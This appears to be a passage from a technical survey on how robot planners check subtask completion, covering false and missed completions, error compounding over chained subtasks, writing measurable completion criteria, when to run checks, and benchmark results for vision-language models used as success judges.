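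Redoing finished work can be harmful even when nothing breaks permanently. The formula treats a repeat as a fresh attempt, so 20% of repeats at a finished subtask undo it. On a crowded shelf the true figure might be much higher. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) studies a business software agent and includes a separate "breakage rate" $b$ for this, the probability that an unnecessary correction spoils a correct step. If $r$ is the probability that a correction repairs a real failure, then in the notation used here checking helps only if

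$$(1-p)(1-f)\,r > p\,(1-a)\,b$$

The left side counts failures that the judge catches and the robot repairs, and the right side counts successes that the judge rejects and the robot then ruins.

For example, suppose the robot repeats each rejected subtask once, without a second check, and that repeating fixes 80% of real failures but ruins finished work 60% of the time. The strict judge then leaves 76% of subtasks done, compared with 80% with no judge and 87% with the lenient judge. The strict judge is better than no judge only if repeating ruins finished work less than about 47% of the time. A builder can measure this rate by telling the robot to put a mug on the shelf when it is already there and recording how often the mug does not stay there.

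### When later subtasks depend on earlier ones

Which subtask goes wrong matters a lot for partial progress, though not for an all-or-nothing score. In the shelf job, a false completion for the mug leaves only the mug unplaced, because the robot can still place the bowl and the tin. But if the robot has to open a cupboard, take out a pan and put it on the stove, falsely believing that the cupboard is open makes the other two subtasks fail as well.

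With the lenient judge, a robot doing ten unconnected subtasks completes about nine on average. If each subtask requires the one before it, the average falls to six, because the robot can't complete any subtask after the first false completion. Without any check, the averages are eight for unconnected subtasks and 3.6 for chained ones. With the strict judge, they are 9.8 and 8.8, so a low false-acceptance rate helps most when the subtasks form a chain.

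However, dependence also makes errors easier to notice. *MobiAgent* (2026), which describes a system for mobile robots, gives an example in which the judge accepted the robot's approach to a trash can while the can was still slightly out of reach. The robot tried to pick up the can until it ran out of retries, and the judge then detected the failure, which triggered a new plan. The paper notes that such false acceptances are rarer in its system than missed completions but waste much more effort, since the robot keeps attempting a subtask that cannot succeed.

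If the robot later discovers and repairs half of its false completions, the success rate with the lenient judge rises from 36% to 61%. $q^n$ is therefore too low for jobs in which later steps expose earlier errors, though the repairs take extra time. It is probably more accurate for the shelf job, because the robot can place the bowl even if the mug is missing.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because a robot can complete every subtask and still fail the job. *LADDER* records episodes in which this happened because the robot broke a rule about the order of the subtasks or about which objects to leave alone. Correctly judging whether each subtask was finished would not have revealed these violations.

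### How errors carry over in experiments

In *Robotouille*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025) had language models make sandwiches, burgers and soup in a simulated kitchen. The planner received an accurate text description of the kitchen after every action, so it could not fail because of poor vision. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, completed 47 of 100 jobs when all actions took effect immediately, but only 11 of 100 when cooking, frying and boiling took time.

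GPT-4o completed 80% of the jobs to make a sandwich with lettuce and tomato, which needed at least 24 steps, but only 40% of the jobs to make a plain hamburger, which needed 10. If every step had the same $q$, success would have fallen steadily as jobs got longer. The researchers think the sandwich jobs went better because they were more like the worked example in the prompt. A builder should therefore estimate $q$ separately for different kinds of subtask instead of multiplying one average figure.

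The researchers also gave each failed run one main cause. Most failures occurred because the planner misunderstood the goal or broke a rule of the kitchen, such as the rule that a cutting board can hold only one item. The category closest to false completion is misreading the state, as when the planner reasons that raw chicken is already cooked. Misreading the state and repeating invalid actions together accounted for only about 4% of failures when actions were immediate and 9% when they took time.

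These figures may be too low, because the researchers classed a run as misunderstanding the goal if the planner used an uncut ingredient without considering whether it needed cutting. Some of those runs could be false completions in the sense used here, since moving on counts as claiming completion, but in others the planner never included cutting among its subtasks. In the runs with immediate actions, mistakes about the goal during execution made up another 36% of failures. So false completions caused somewhere between almost none and about 40% of the failures.

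The three simplest jobs that involved cooking provide clearer evidence. Misreading the state caused 5 of 21 failures there, and 7 of 18 when the prompt described the kitchen's rules in more detail. The planner tended to assume that meat on a stove was cooked. This false completion comes from confusing the start of a process with its end, and the same error could occur in any subtask that takes time, such as filling a pot.

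Another experiment tested whether the planner would detect that a finished subtask had been undone. In six jobs that involved cutting, the simulator gave each cut item a 33% chance of becoming uncut again, at most once per run. The average success rate across the six jobs fell from 47% to 8%. (I calculated these averages from the paper's figures for the individual jobs, which don't match its printed totals.) The few successes came when the item reverted immediately, while the planner was still cutting. When the item reverted later, GPT-4o generally failed to recover, even though the text description gave the item's true state. A strict step limit may explain some of the drop, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result is still a reason not to rely too heavily on later observations to correct an earlier error.

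Robot experiments show a similar gap between single steps and whole jobs. Wang and colleagues' VLA succeeded in 80% of short manipulation tasks, but a system combining it with a planner completed only 19 of 100 simulated household jobs, each with 2 to 15 subtasks. The formula gives about 19% for an unchecked job with seven or eight subtasks, so compounding alone could explain this gap. But the jobs also required driving between work areas, which the short tasks did not test.

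For each of the 81 failed runs, Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest error that the robot did not recover from within three replanning attempts. They attributed 53% of failures to manipulation, 26% to navigation and the robot's position, and 21% to planning, which includes losing track of what was already done. False completions may have contributed to more than 21% of the failures, because if the robot misses a grasp and the planner carries on as if it were holding the object, this method attributes the failure to the grasp. That is reasonable for finding what went wrong first, but it doesn't show whether the run could have succeeded if the planner had recognized the missed grasp.

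Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of wrong verdicts by adding errors to their success detector in simulation. Error rates of up to about 10% did no harm. Above that, false acceptances reduced performance drastically, and missed completions reduced it moderately. The direction of these effects agrees with the formula, but small errors did less harm than it predicts. With $p = 0.8$ and 10% errors of each kind, the formula gives a ten-subtask job only a 76% chance of being done. The difference is probably because their planner looks at the scene again each time the detector returns control, so it can repeat an instruction that hasn't worked. The researchers also warn that a real detector's errors tend to persist from one moment to the next, so a real detector with a 10% error rate could do more harm than their random errors did.

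*Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* provides less direct evidence. When its system ran the success detector every 10 seconds instead of after a grasp or release, average progress on 12 simulated household jobs fell by 47%. In one run, the detector marked "pick up the trash can" as complete because the can was visible, although the gripper hadn't closed, and the robot drove off without it. More frequent checks create more chances for this error. If a detector wrongly accepts an unfinished subtask in 6% of checks, it has a 46% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent checks. But the change also caused missed completions that kept the VLA in control for too long, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

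### Wrong verdicts as training labels and test scores

A false completion can also do harm after the task ends. The household robot in the previous section stored false reports as memories, and other systems use completion verdicts to train or score the robot.

In *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024), five robot arms made more than 30,000 unsupervised attempts at tabletop tasks. A VLM classified each attempt as a success or failure from its last image, and the system, SOAR, then trained on the attempts classified as successes. When the researchers labelled 546 attempts by hand, they found that the VLM had identified every success, but only 63% of the attempts it classified as successes were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about a third of failures, and that 37% of the attempts available for training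 as successes were failures.

The effect of a false completion on the robot depends on how the robot learns. One policy learned to connect written instructions with movements. If the VLM wrongly accepts a failed attempt to open a drawer, this policy learns the failed movement as a way to open drawers. Its average success rate on six tasks was 32% after training on data from the same scene and 28% with data from all ten scenes. The other policy learned to reach goal images, which showed what the robot had actually achieved. A wrong verdict could still add a useless attempt to its training data, but not a false label. Its success rate rose from 58% to 65% with the additional data.

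Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference partly to wrong success labels. That is plausible, but the two policies also differ in other ways. The fall from 32% to 28% is also only about two attempts if they tested each task ten times, as the rounded results suggest. A cleaner test would be to train the same policy once on the VLM's labels and once on correct ones.

The formula for $q$ suggests that the VLM's success labels are least reliable at the start of training, when the robot fails most often. About 36% of SOAR's attempts succeeded. If only 10% had, three quarters of the attempts the same VLM accepted would have been failures.

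Verdicts cause fewer problems when they are used as scores, at least for ranking policies. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) is a system that tests robot policies around the clock. A VLM trained on about 1,000 images of each scene judges the result, and another policy resets the objects. The researchers used a judge only if its accuracy was above 95%. Across six policies and five tasks, the automatic scores had an average correlation of 0.94 with scores from human-run tests.

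A judge like this can rank policies well and still give misleading scores to weak ones. The success rate it reports is $pa + (1-p)f$. With $a = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$, a policy that never succeeds scores 5%, and a policy that succeeds 90% of the time scores 86%. The order is right, but the weak policy appears to have learned something. In *AutoEval*, the automatic system counted 5 successes in 50 attempts for one policy closing a drawer, while people counted none in 50. The largest gap was for another policy folding a cloth, where the automatic system counted 12 successes in 50 attempts and people counted 3 in 50. Part of each gap may be chance, because the automatic system and the people scored different attempts.

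When the researchers examined 50 automatic trials of putting a toy eggplant in a sink, they found three false successes, all after the reset had failed. The eggplant was probably still in the sink from an earlier trial, so the judge could have read the image correctly even though the robot hadn't put the eggplant there in that trial. They recommend that a person review the trials afterwards, remove those with failed resets and correct the remaining labels, which takes one or two minutes for 50 trials.

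## Writing completion criteria and choosing when to check them

A judge can only be right or wrong about whether a subtask is done if someone has defined "done", and instructions rarely define it. "Throw the soda can away" could become the completion criterion "one soda can is in the trash can", which describes a state of the world, or "the robot placed the can in the trash can", which describes an action. A single image of the inside of the trash can may be enough to check the first criterion but not the second, because the image would look the same if a person had dropped the soda can in. To judge the action, a detector needs images from before and after, or a record of the robot's movements, and has to connect them correctly.

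State criteria still need careful wording. Counting avoids confusion with objects that were already there, so the criterion for the second can becomes "two soda cans are in the trash can". A can that the robot is still holding inside the rim could meet this criterion, so a placement criterion should also require that the robot has released the object. The completion check in *EVO-WAM* (2026) covers the goal, the release and whether the objects have stayed consistent, and it counts an uncertain answer as a no. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a system that accepts seeing an object in the gripper as proof of a secure grasp, but requires fresh evidence about the destination before it counts progress towards placing the object.

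Some tasks, such as petting a cat, leave no state to check, so *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes separate action goals for them in its benchmark. *EventSync* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to press a syrup pump twice. The pump head passes through the same height on its way down and up, so one image can't show whether the first press is over. The *EventSync* completion monitor therefore receives an image from the start of the subtask, the current image and the gripper's path.

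### Turning a vague criterion into a measurement

Ren, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Cybo-Waiter*, have a humanoid robot's planner write each condition in a form that a program can evaluate. A condition names something to measure $\phi$ (such as the height gap between a mug and a shelf), the objects involved, a comparison, a threshold $v$ and a number of consecutive camera frames $n$. If the comparison is "at most", the condition holds at time $t$ when

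$$\phi(u) \le v \quad \text{for every frame } u \text{ from } t-n+1 \text{ to } t$$

Requiring the check to pass on several frames in a row stops a mug from counting as placed while it falls past the right height. It also causes some missed completions. If each frame independently gives the right answer 95% of the time for a correctly placed mug, ten frames in a row will all pass only about 60% of the time, so the robot will often have to keep checking. The requirement also doesn't prevent errors that persist across frames, such as mistaking a bowl for the mug.

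The same format works for other subtasks. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and a builder would choose them based on the objects and sensors involved.

| Vague criterion | Checkable version | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The mug is put away | The mug's base is over the shelf and within 2 cm of its surface, and the gripper is at least 5 cm away, for 10 frames | A depth camera with a view of the shelf, and the gripper's position |
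| The drawer is closed | The drawer front is within 3 mm of its fully shut position one second after the gripper lets go | A contact switch on the drawer, or a gentle push that meets the stop at the expected position |
| The plug is in the socket | The plug has moved at least 15 mm past first contact and doesn't slide out under a light pull | The arm's position and a force reading, and ideally a sign that the power is on |

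A camera is probably enough to check the mug, but not the drawer or the plug. From the front, a drawer that is 1 cm open looks much like a closed one, and the 1.5 cm discrepancy between cameras on Bai and colleagues' robot is five times the drawer's tolerance. The socket hides the part of the plug that needs checking.

Insertion is also hard, which makes a good criterion more valuable. In *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, Chen, Fang and Liu (2026) tested a robot system on a simulated peg insertion task. It succeeded in only 9 of 50 episodes, and 36 of the 41 failures ran out of time. The researchers haven't determined whether planning, monitoring or movement caused the failures, so some of these episodes might include missed completions.

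Ren and colleagues' system judges completion from the geometric measurements whenever they are reliable. It consults a VLM when the measurements are missing or ambiguous, or when completion depends on something other than geometry. If the two disagree, the robot looks again before it declares success. This order seems sensible because a measured gap of 6 cm is easier to check and debug than a VLM's yes or no.

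### A checker that waits for the gripper

MPVI, the household robot system in *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning*, uses a VLM to judge whether each subtask is complete, so most of its design effort goes into the completion criteria and when to check them. A language model splits the job into navigation and manipulation subtasks and writes a criterion for each. A conventional route planner drives the robot to the right place, and a VLA then handles the objects there. The VLM that checks completion is Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to be strict and accept only if it is confident.

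MPVI has three safeguards against false completions:

- **State criteria.** The planning prompt requires a description of the end state. It gives "The object is in the container" as a good criterion and "The robot puts the object in the container" as a bad one.
- **Only the last state before driving.** The system groups consecutive manipulation subtasks and checks only the result of the last one. If the robot has to pick up a soda can and put it in the trash can, the checker never has to judge the grasp.
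- **Gripper and arm signals.** Each check waits for signs of a grasp or release. For a grasp, the sign is a gripper that closes and stops at a width above zero, since an empty gripper would normally close all the way.

Checking only the last state works well when that state implies the earlier ones. For example, a can in the trash must have been moved there. But if the group is "put the candle in the cabinet" and "close the cabinet", the criterion "the cabinet is closed" would be met even with the candle on the floor. The closed door would also block the view of the inside, so the planner would have to check the candle before the door closes.

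The checker's choice of camera also matters. The paper's description of the checker mentions only the head camera, but in its example of a successful grasp check, the VLM receives the view from the wrist of the hand that just closed. The wrist view is probably better for checking a grasp, but it may show little of a placement once the hand has moved away.

If the checker doesn't accept the result within a fixed time, MPVI marks the subtask as failed and starts the next one anyway. This isn't a false completion, because the record is correct. The robot can still end up in the same trouble, for example by setting off to collect cans without the trash can it was supposed to carry. (The section on connecting the verdict to the robot's next action covers alternatives.)

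#### What the results show about the checker

The researchers compared MPVI with the same VLA working alone on 50 simulated household tasks, each with ten different starting arrangements. The average score, measured as the share of a task's goal conditions that were true at the end, was about 0.08 for the VLA alone and about 0.17 with MPVI. The score rose on 31 tasks, stayed the same on 16 and fell on 3. Both systems scored zero on 15 of the 16 unchanged tasks, including attaching a camera to a tripod, which needs more dexterity than the VLA has.

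The researchers also changed parts of the system on a subset of 12 tasks. These averages come from their scores for the individual tasks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| VLA alone | 0.14 |
| Full MPVI | 0.29 |
| Check every 10 seconds instead of on gripper and arm signals | 0.16 |
| VLA drives the robot, with the same plan and checker | 0.20 |
| Simulator supplies the objects' true positions | 0.34 |

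The drop in performance from checking every 10 seconds, mentioned in the previous section, removes nearly all of MPVI's advantage over the VLA alone. Timing therefore matters in this system, but the result doesn't isolate the checker's contribution, because the version that checks every 10 seconds uses the same VLM and criteria. No version replaces the checker with a simple timer, uses action criteria, or checks every subtask in a group. The paper also gives no error rate for the checker. State criteria are a good idea because an image can show a state, but these experiments don't measure how much they help.

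### Writing criteria as logic

A sentence such as "the table is ready for dinner" leaves a lot open. A logical formula forces the planner to list the objects and relations that count. Li and colleagues used linear temporal logic, which describes how conditions should hold over time. One of their examples gives the stages of browsing the internet:

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{ontop(character, chair)}\\ &\textbf{then } \text{holds\_rh(character, mouse)} \land \text{holds\_lh(character, keyboard)}\\ &\textbf{then } \text{facing(character, computer)}\end{aligned}$$

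The character is on the chair, later holds the mouse in the right hand and the keyboard in the left at the same time, and after that faces the computer.

Under the benchmark's rules, a state in a formula like this counts if it was true at any moment in the relevant stretch of the record. That works for checking whether a plan went through its stages, but it would be a bad rule for a robot's completion check, because a mug that reached the shelf and then fell would pass. The goals that models write for the benchmark are safer because they list actions in order and then give conditions on the final state. The benchmark's logic also lacks the usual operators for "always" and "until", so it can't express a condition such as keeping a pan level all the way to the stove.

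A formula is useful only if it captures what the person meant. Li and colleagues had 18 language models translate instructions into goals and compared the results with reference goals, using the F1 score, which combines the share of written conditions that were correct with the share of correct conditions that the model found. The best score was 82.7% in the simulated household environment BEHAVIOR but only 42.7% in another, VirtualHome. There, GPT-4o found 59% of the correct conditions, but only 26% of the conditions it wrote were correct. Many of the incorrect ones were intermediate steps. For a task about having a drink, it included an open freezer in the final goal, so a robot that closed the freezer would not meet the criterion.

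Leaving out a required condition can make a checker accept an unfinished subtask. For "serve a meal", all the models wrote that the chicken should be on the table, when it should have been on a plate on the table. A checker using that criterion would accept a chicken lying directly on the table, and might reject one that was served properly.

These models are old, but a later system in *ReCAPA* (2026) does only slightly better, scoring 84.8% on BEHAVIOR. A goal with a high F1 score can still omit an important condition. In an example from *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026), the instruction is to wash dishes with a dishwasher. The correct goal has five conditions: the dishwasher is closed and switched on, and the plate, cup and soap are in it. The model's first answer omitted the soap and still had an F1 score of 0.889, although a robot could meet that criterion by running the dishwasher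 without soap.

However, when the researchers drew nine answers from the model, they got three distinct goals, one of which was complete. A builder could similarly generate several candidate criteria for each subtask and have a person review the differences before the robot uses them.

### Turning criteria into code

*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) also has a model write the criteria, but compiles them into a program that runs while the robot moves. When the instruction is to carry a pan of bread to the stove without losing the bread, GPT-4o writes some constraints that must hold throughout, such as the bread staying in the pan, and others that must hold on completion, such as the pan being directly above the stove.

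A separate model then finds the relevant parts of each object in the camera images. The system reduces these parts to a few points, lines or surfaces in 3D, and GPT-4o writes a short program that does arithmetic on their positions. To check that the pan is level, the program might measure the angle between the pan's surface and the horizontal and allow up to 15°. A tracking program updates the points as the robot moves. If a constraint fails, the robot stops and the planner receives the reason. GPT-4o writes the program once per subtask, so the system doesn't need to call GPT-4o for each check.

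The researchers compared this with two older methods, running each 60 times per condition in simulation. Inner Monologue checks only at the end of each subtask, while DoReMi queries a VLM frequently during the subtask.

| Task | No monitor | Check at end of subtask | Frequent VLM checks | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks that the gripper often drops | 22% | 75% | 77% | 88% |
| Stacking with placement errors of up to 3 cm | 15% | 40% | 40% | 63% |
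| Sweeping half the blocks into an area | 0% | 18% | 17% | 75% |

Frequent VLM checks were hardly more successful than a single check at the end, but they saved some time. When blocks often dropped, runs averaged 34 seconds instead of 43. The code probably did better because it measured positions instead of estimating them from images. In the sweeping task, for example, it could count the points inside the target area.

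An inaccurate monitor can be worse than no monitor. In a simulated tea-pouring task, the robot succeeded in 10% to 20% of runs with no monitor, 0% with frequent VLM checks, and 30% to 50% with code-based checks. A plausible explanation is that a single image doesn't show small changes in a teapot's tilt very well, and every wrong verdict interrupted the robot. However, each condition had only ten runs, and VLMs have improved since 2024.

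In pick-and-place trials on a real arm with a dexterous hand, the researchers moved objects during the grasp or took them out of the hand. With the code, the robot completed 90% to 97% of the trials, depending on the type of object and disturbance. It completed 60% to 87% with frequent VLM checks and none without a monitor.

Code still depends on what the cameras capture. In a simulated task to put a book on a shelf, using one camera view instead of several reduced success from 65% to 40%. Inserting a pen in a holder succeeded in only 6 of 10 simulated runs, even without disturbances.

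Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often the program's verdicts were correct, because they consider that measure inapplicable to a continuous check. This reason isn't very convincing, since they could have recorded the verdict at the end of each subtask and compared it with the simulator's true state. As a result, we know that the whole system worked better, but not the program's true-acceptance or false-acceptance rate.

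### When to check

A builder can check a criterion constantly, at fixed intervals, when something happens, or only at the end.

| Timing | What it costs | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Constantly | A judge fast enough to keep up with the robot | Many chances to accept an unfinished subtask |
| At fixed intervals | Calls to the judge when nothing has changed | Late handovers, and results that come and go between checks |
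| On an event | A signal that reliably marks the right moment | Changes that don't produce the signal |
| Only at the end | Very little | Failures that were easier to fix earlier |

*SeqVLA* (2025) describes a robot that checks for completion constantly. Each time its VLA chooses movements, it also outputs a number between 0 and 1 for whether to continue the current subtask, and the robot moves on when the number drops below 0.2. The robot rarely stopped at the right time with a threshold of 0.1, and often stopped too early with higher thresholds. Raising the threshold therefore reduces missed completions but increases false ones, so a builder has to set it for each task.

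Speed matters a lot for this kind of checking. Zhao and colleagues trained a small monitor that takes about 20 milliseconds per check, compared with 216 milliseconds for a VLM they trained for the same purpose. On RoboMME, a benchmark of 16 simulated tasks that depend on remembering earlier events, 62.0% of episodes succeeded with the small monitor and 59.8% with the VLM. The small monitor's success rate was 59.0% when it didn't receive the gripper's path as an input.

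The same study has the most direct comparison of timing. In its fixed schedules, the planner chose a subtask either every time the VLA needed a new batch of movements or every fourth time. In the event-driven version, the planner acted only when the monitor detected a completion.

| Planner called | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| For every batch of movements | 55.5% |
| For every fourth batch | 52.1% |
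| When the monitor detects completion | 62.0% |

The event-driven version called the planner about as often as the schedule that called it every fourth batch, and 71% less often than the one that called it every batch. In a task of swinging a cube back and forth, it also reduced the share of episodes with a completion recorded too early from 64% to 10%. But the fixed schedules had no monitor, so the versions differed in evidence as well as timing. Calling the planner four times as often gained only 3.4 percentage points. As with the stacking blocks, checking more often seems to help less than having better evidence.

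Tests on a real arm suggest that this evidence matters most when a finished subtask leaves no visible result. With ten trials per task, adding the monitor raised successes from 0 to 9 in the swinging task, where the number of completed swings cannot be seen afterwards. It added at most one success in the other three tasks, which involved uncovering or placing objects and so left visible results, such as a cube in a basket.

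The "event" in these systems usually comes from a check that needs little compute and runs all the time. In Chen and colleagues' RoboMME system, a small VLM checks for completion after every 16 movement steps, and the system calls GPT-6 Astra only when the small model reports completion or a task-specific event occurs. This took 3.63 Astra calls per episode, whereas calling it before every batch of movements would have taken about 25. Each call also adds delay. When the simulator kept running while Astra worked, the robot used up its step limit in most episodes before an answer arrived. The researchers did not measure the small model's error rate or test fixed intervals, and they warn that a false completion corrupts the record Astra uses for later decisions.

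A large model can also check a small monitor's reports. *Reasoning on Call* (Cen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the large model when the monitor signals that the robot should move on, when progress stalls or reverses, and just before the robot grasps or releases something. Checking before a release is useful because the robot can still reposition a mug that is about to miss the shelf. Across nine simulated tasks, the system succeeded in 98.1% of trials, compared with 63.7% when the monitor decided alone. On a real arm, it succeeded in 22 of 30 trials instead of 17. But the large model could also correct movements or take over the arm, so better judgments explain only part of the gain.

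It used about 2.9 million tokens (units of text and image data) per simulated episode, compared with 8.3 million for a system in which a large model kept reviewing the robot's proposed movements. That system also used a different large model and had no monitor trained on the tasks, so the timing of checks is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference.

For the shelf job, a reasonable design would monitor the gripper continuously and check the mug's position once the gripper has opened and moved away. It would also check all three objects again before the planner reports the job done, in case the bowl has pushed the mug off.

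## Using a general vision-language model as the judge

Some completion criteria are hard to measure. A program that decides whether a towel is neatly folded would take a lot of work to write and would be useless for checking a mug. The builder can instead send images of the result to a general VLM, meaning one not trained specifically to detect robot failures, and ask in ordinary language whether the subtask is done.

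*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) treats success detection as visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. Researchers had usually trained a separate detector for each set of tasks, and these detectors often failed when the wording or the camera view changed. Du and colleagues inserted each task into the question "Did the robot successfully {task}?" and trained Flamingo, an early vision-language model, to answer yes or no. Flamingo handled new wording and camera views better than detectors designed for a single setting. It needed human-labelled examples from each setting, but current models can answer such questions without them.

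### From an instruction to a verdict

The builder has to decide which images to send, from which cameras, what to ask, and what form the answer should take.

Judging from one image of the final state takes the least computation, but the image doesn't show how the scene looked before. Du and colleagues cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds and asked the question about each clip. For real robot tasks, they counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last. That rule would probably have prevented the false successes in *AutoEval*, where the toy eggplant seems to have been in the sink before the robot started.

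Judges usually do better with several frames than with one. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, measured how often a judge scored a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories, a judge trained on robot videos did so 89% of the time with ten frames and 78% with only the last frame. Going from four frames to ten helped another model much less (88% to 90%). Even ten frames can miss a brief slip or spill. Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model that Google built to plan and monitor robots' work, therefore judges video instead of still images, according to Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*.

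Extra cameras help if the model combines their views correctly. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) give an example in which the model uses several views at once to judge whether a robot has put a blue pen into a black holder. The prompt in *LADDER* tells the model that all the images show the same moment, that some may not include the goal, and that a close-up counts for more when the goal is small or partly hidden.

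The same prompt has the model count the objects of the right kind at the goal instead of answering yes or no. The count leaves out any objects the gripper still holds. If the goal is a container whose inside the cameras can't see, an object counts as inside when it is neither in the gripper nor anywhere else in the scene. This is reasonable for a deep bin, but a tin of tea that had rolled off the table and out of view would also count as placed.

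Stricter wording can cause the opposite error, where the judge rejects a subtask that succeeded. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge videos made by a generative model, in which objects sometimes jump into place. The judge must see the gripper touching the object while the object moves, and must answer "failure" if the object reaches the goal only after the gripper has let go. With real recordings, that last rule would reject a soda can dropped correctly into a trash can.

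A one-word answer from the judge is enough. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) gives its model the overall goal and a video of the steps so far, and asks whether a particular step, such as grasping a coffee capsule, is finished. Chen instead asked general models for a probability of success, which lets a builder require, say, 80% before the robot moves on, and raise that threshold if too many failed steps pass.

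### FailBench

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts, 1,176 of them failures. The attempts came from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and 2 with simulated ones. Each attempt has an instruction, a recording or a few images, and a success or failure label from its source. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

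Using many sources matters because a judge can do well on one and badly on another. WorldGym, an earlier study, measured a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for GPT-4o on recordings of one family of robot policies, but GPT-4o averaged 0.69 on FailBench.

The way the failures arose also matters. If researchers create failures by one method, a detector may learn to recognise traces of the method. Most of FailBench's failures happened without anyone arranging them:

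| How the failures arose | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 848 | A policy runs out of time while moving items between bins |
| A person or script caused them | 168 | A person steering the arm makes a deliberate mistake in a kitchen task |
| Researchers created them from existing recordings | 100 | An edited movement leaves an object in the wrong place |
| Undocumented | 60 | |

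Six of the detectors were general VLMs, two were trained for general robot work, and five were built to detect failures. Models that accept video received the recording, and the others received 32 evenly spaced frames. The researchers calculated balanced accuracy for each source and averaged the results, leaving out one source that contains only failures.

| Model | Training | Mean balanced accuracy |
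|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 |

The five purpose-built detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.63, no better than the general models they were trained from. Gemma came close to the top score, and its weights are public, so a robot builder can run it without sending camera images from a home to an outside company.

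Gemini's 0.77 matches both the lenient and the strict judge in the earlier calculation, although the strict one did far better with unlimited retries. FailBench doesn't give Gemini's overall accuracy on successes and failures separately, so we can't tell which of the two it resembles. FailBench also covers only robot arms with two-fingered grippers working at a table. A humanoid or a robot that drives between rooms may give a judge harder views.

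### Movement is easier to judge than contact

The average hides large differences between sources. These six show the range:

| Source | Task | Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Tabletop tasks with deliberate mistakes | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| PhAIL | Moving items from bin to bin | 80 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| UR5-Fail | Picking, placing and pushing | 139 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
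| ArmnetBench | Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding | 300 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RH20T | Many skills, with a person steering | 300 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| REASSEMBLE | Assembling and removing parts on a board | 124 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Some of these scores are imprecise. PhAIL has only 13 successes, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the score by nearly four points. The REASSEMBLE score of 0.60 has a rough 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.69. No detector scored higher on REASSEMBLE in the main comparison, and the average across all 13 detectors was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

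Navasardyan and colleagues argue that judges do well when they can follow an object's movement and badly when success depends on contact. Moving a mug from the counter to the shelf changes a large part of the image and is visible from most views, but when a peg stops a millimetre short of its seat, the image hardly changes. The researchers note that only a few dozen pixels may show whether the peg is seated, and the gripper can easily cover them. A model may also lack information about what a correctly fitted part looks like on that board.

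This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it by looking through examples, without labeling every attempt by the kind of evidence needed to judge it and comparing the scores. The explanation also doesn't obviously account for Gemini's 0.60 on RH20T, which covers many skills besides assembly.

Chen's results suggest that a VLM's accuracy as a judge depends more on whether the outcome is visible than on whether the task involves contact. Across 80 attempts to put a ring on a peg or unclip a cable, GPT-6 Astra judged success with a balanced accuracy of 96% from only four frames. Both tasks depend on contact, but a ring that has missed the peg is easy to see. A VLM is therefore a reasonable judge of the ring task, but a poor judge of whether a plug is in place when the socket hides it.

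### Three wrong verdicts

In one FailBench recording, a robot has to put an apple in a bowl. The gripper drops the apple after about 63 seconds, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma answered "success". Its written reasoning included a verification step, which stated that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. Gemma probably described the outcome implied by the instruction, much as the planners in *HEAL* invented books to put on a shelf. Another camera might not have helped, because the images already showed an empty bowl.

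Gemma also misjudged an attempt to grasp a bunch of grapes, filmed by three cameras. In one view, the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws. The other two showed them still on the table, and the jaws had never closed. Gemma received all three views, reported that the grapes were inside the jaws, and again answered "success". A single image shows depth poorly, so an object behind or in front of the gripper can look as if the gripper is holding it. A builder could ask about each view separately and reject the grasp if any clear view shows the grapes on the table, though reading the width of the gripper would be simpler.

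In a third attempt, the robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma wrote "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" and then accepted the attempt without answering the question. This is partly due to the instruction, which doesn't specify how far in the toy has to be. "The drawer can close without touching the toy" would be a better criterion.

### Voting and cropping

Different models make different mistakes, so combining them should help. Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of the three strongest detectors. The vote scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone. It scored only 0.55 on assembly, and it costs about three times as much.

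The gain was small because the models are often wrong about the same attempts. If their errors were independent, the vote would have scored roughly 0.83, and all three models would have been wrong on about 40 attempts instead of 134. Eleven of the 13 detectors (all except two that nearly always answer "failure") were wrong on the same 59 attempts. Some of those 59 may have wrong labels, but others probably don't show the outcome clearly enough for any model to judge.

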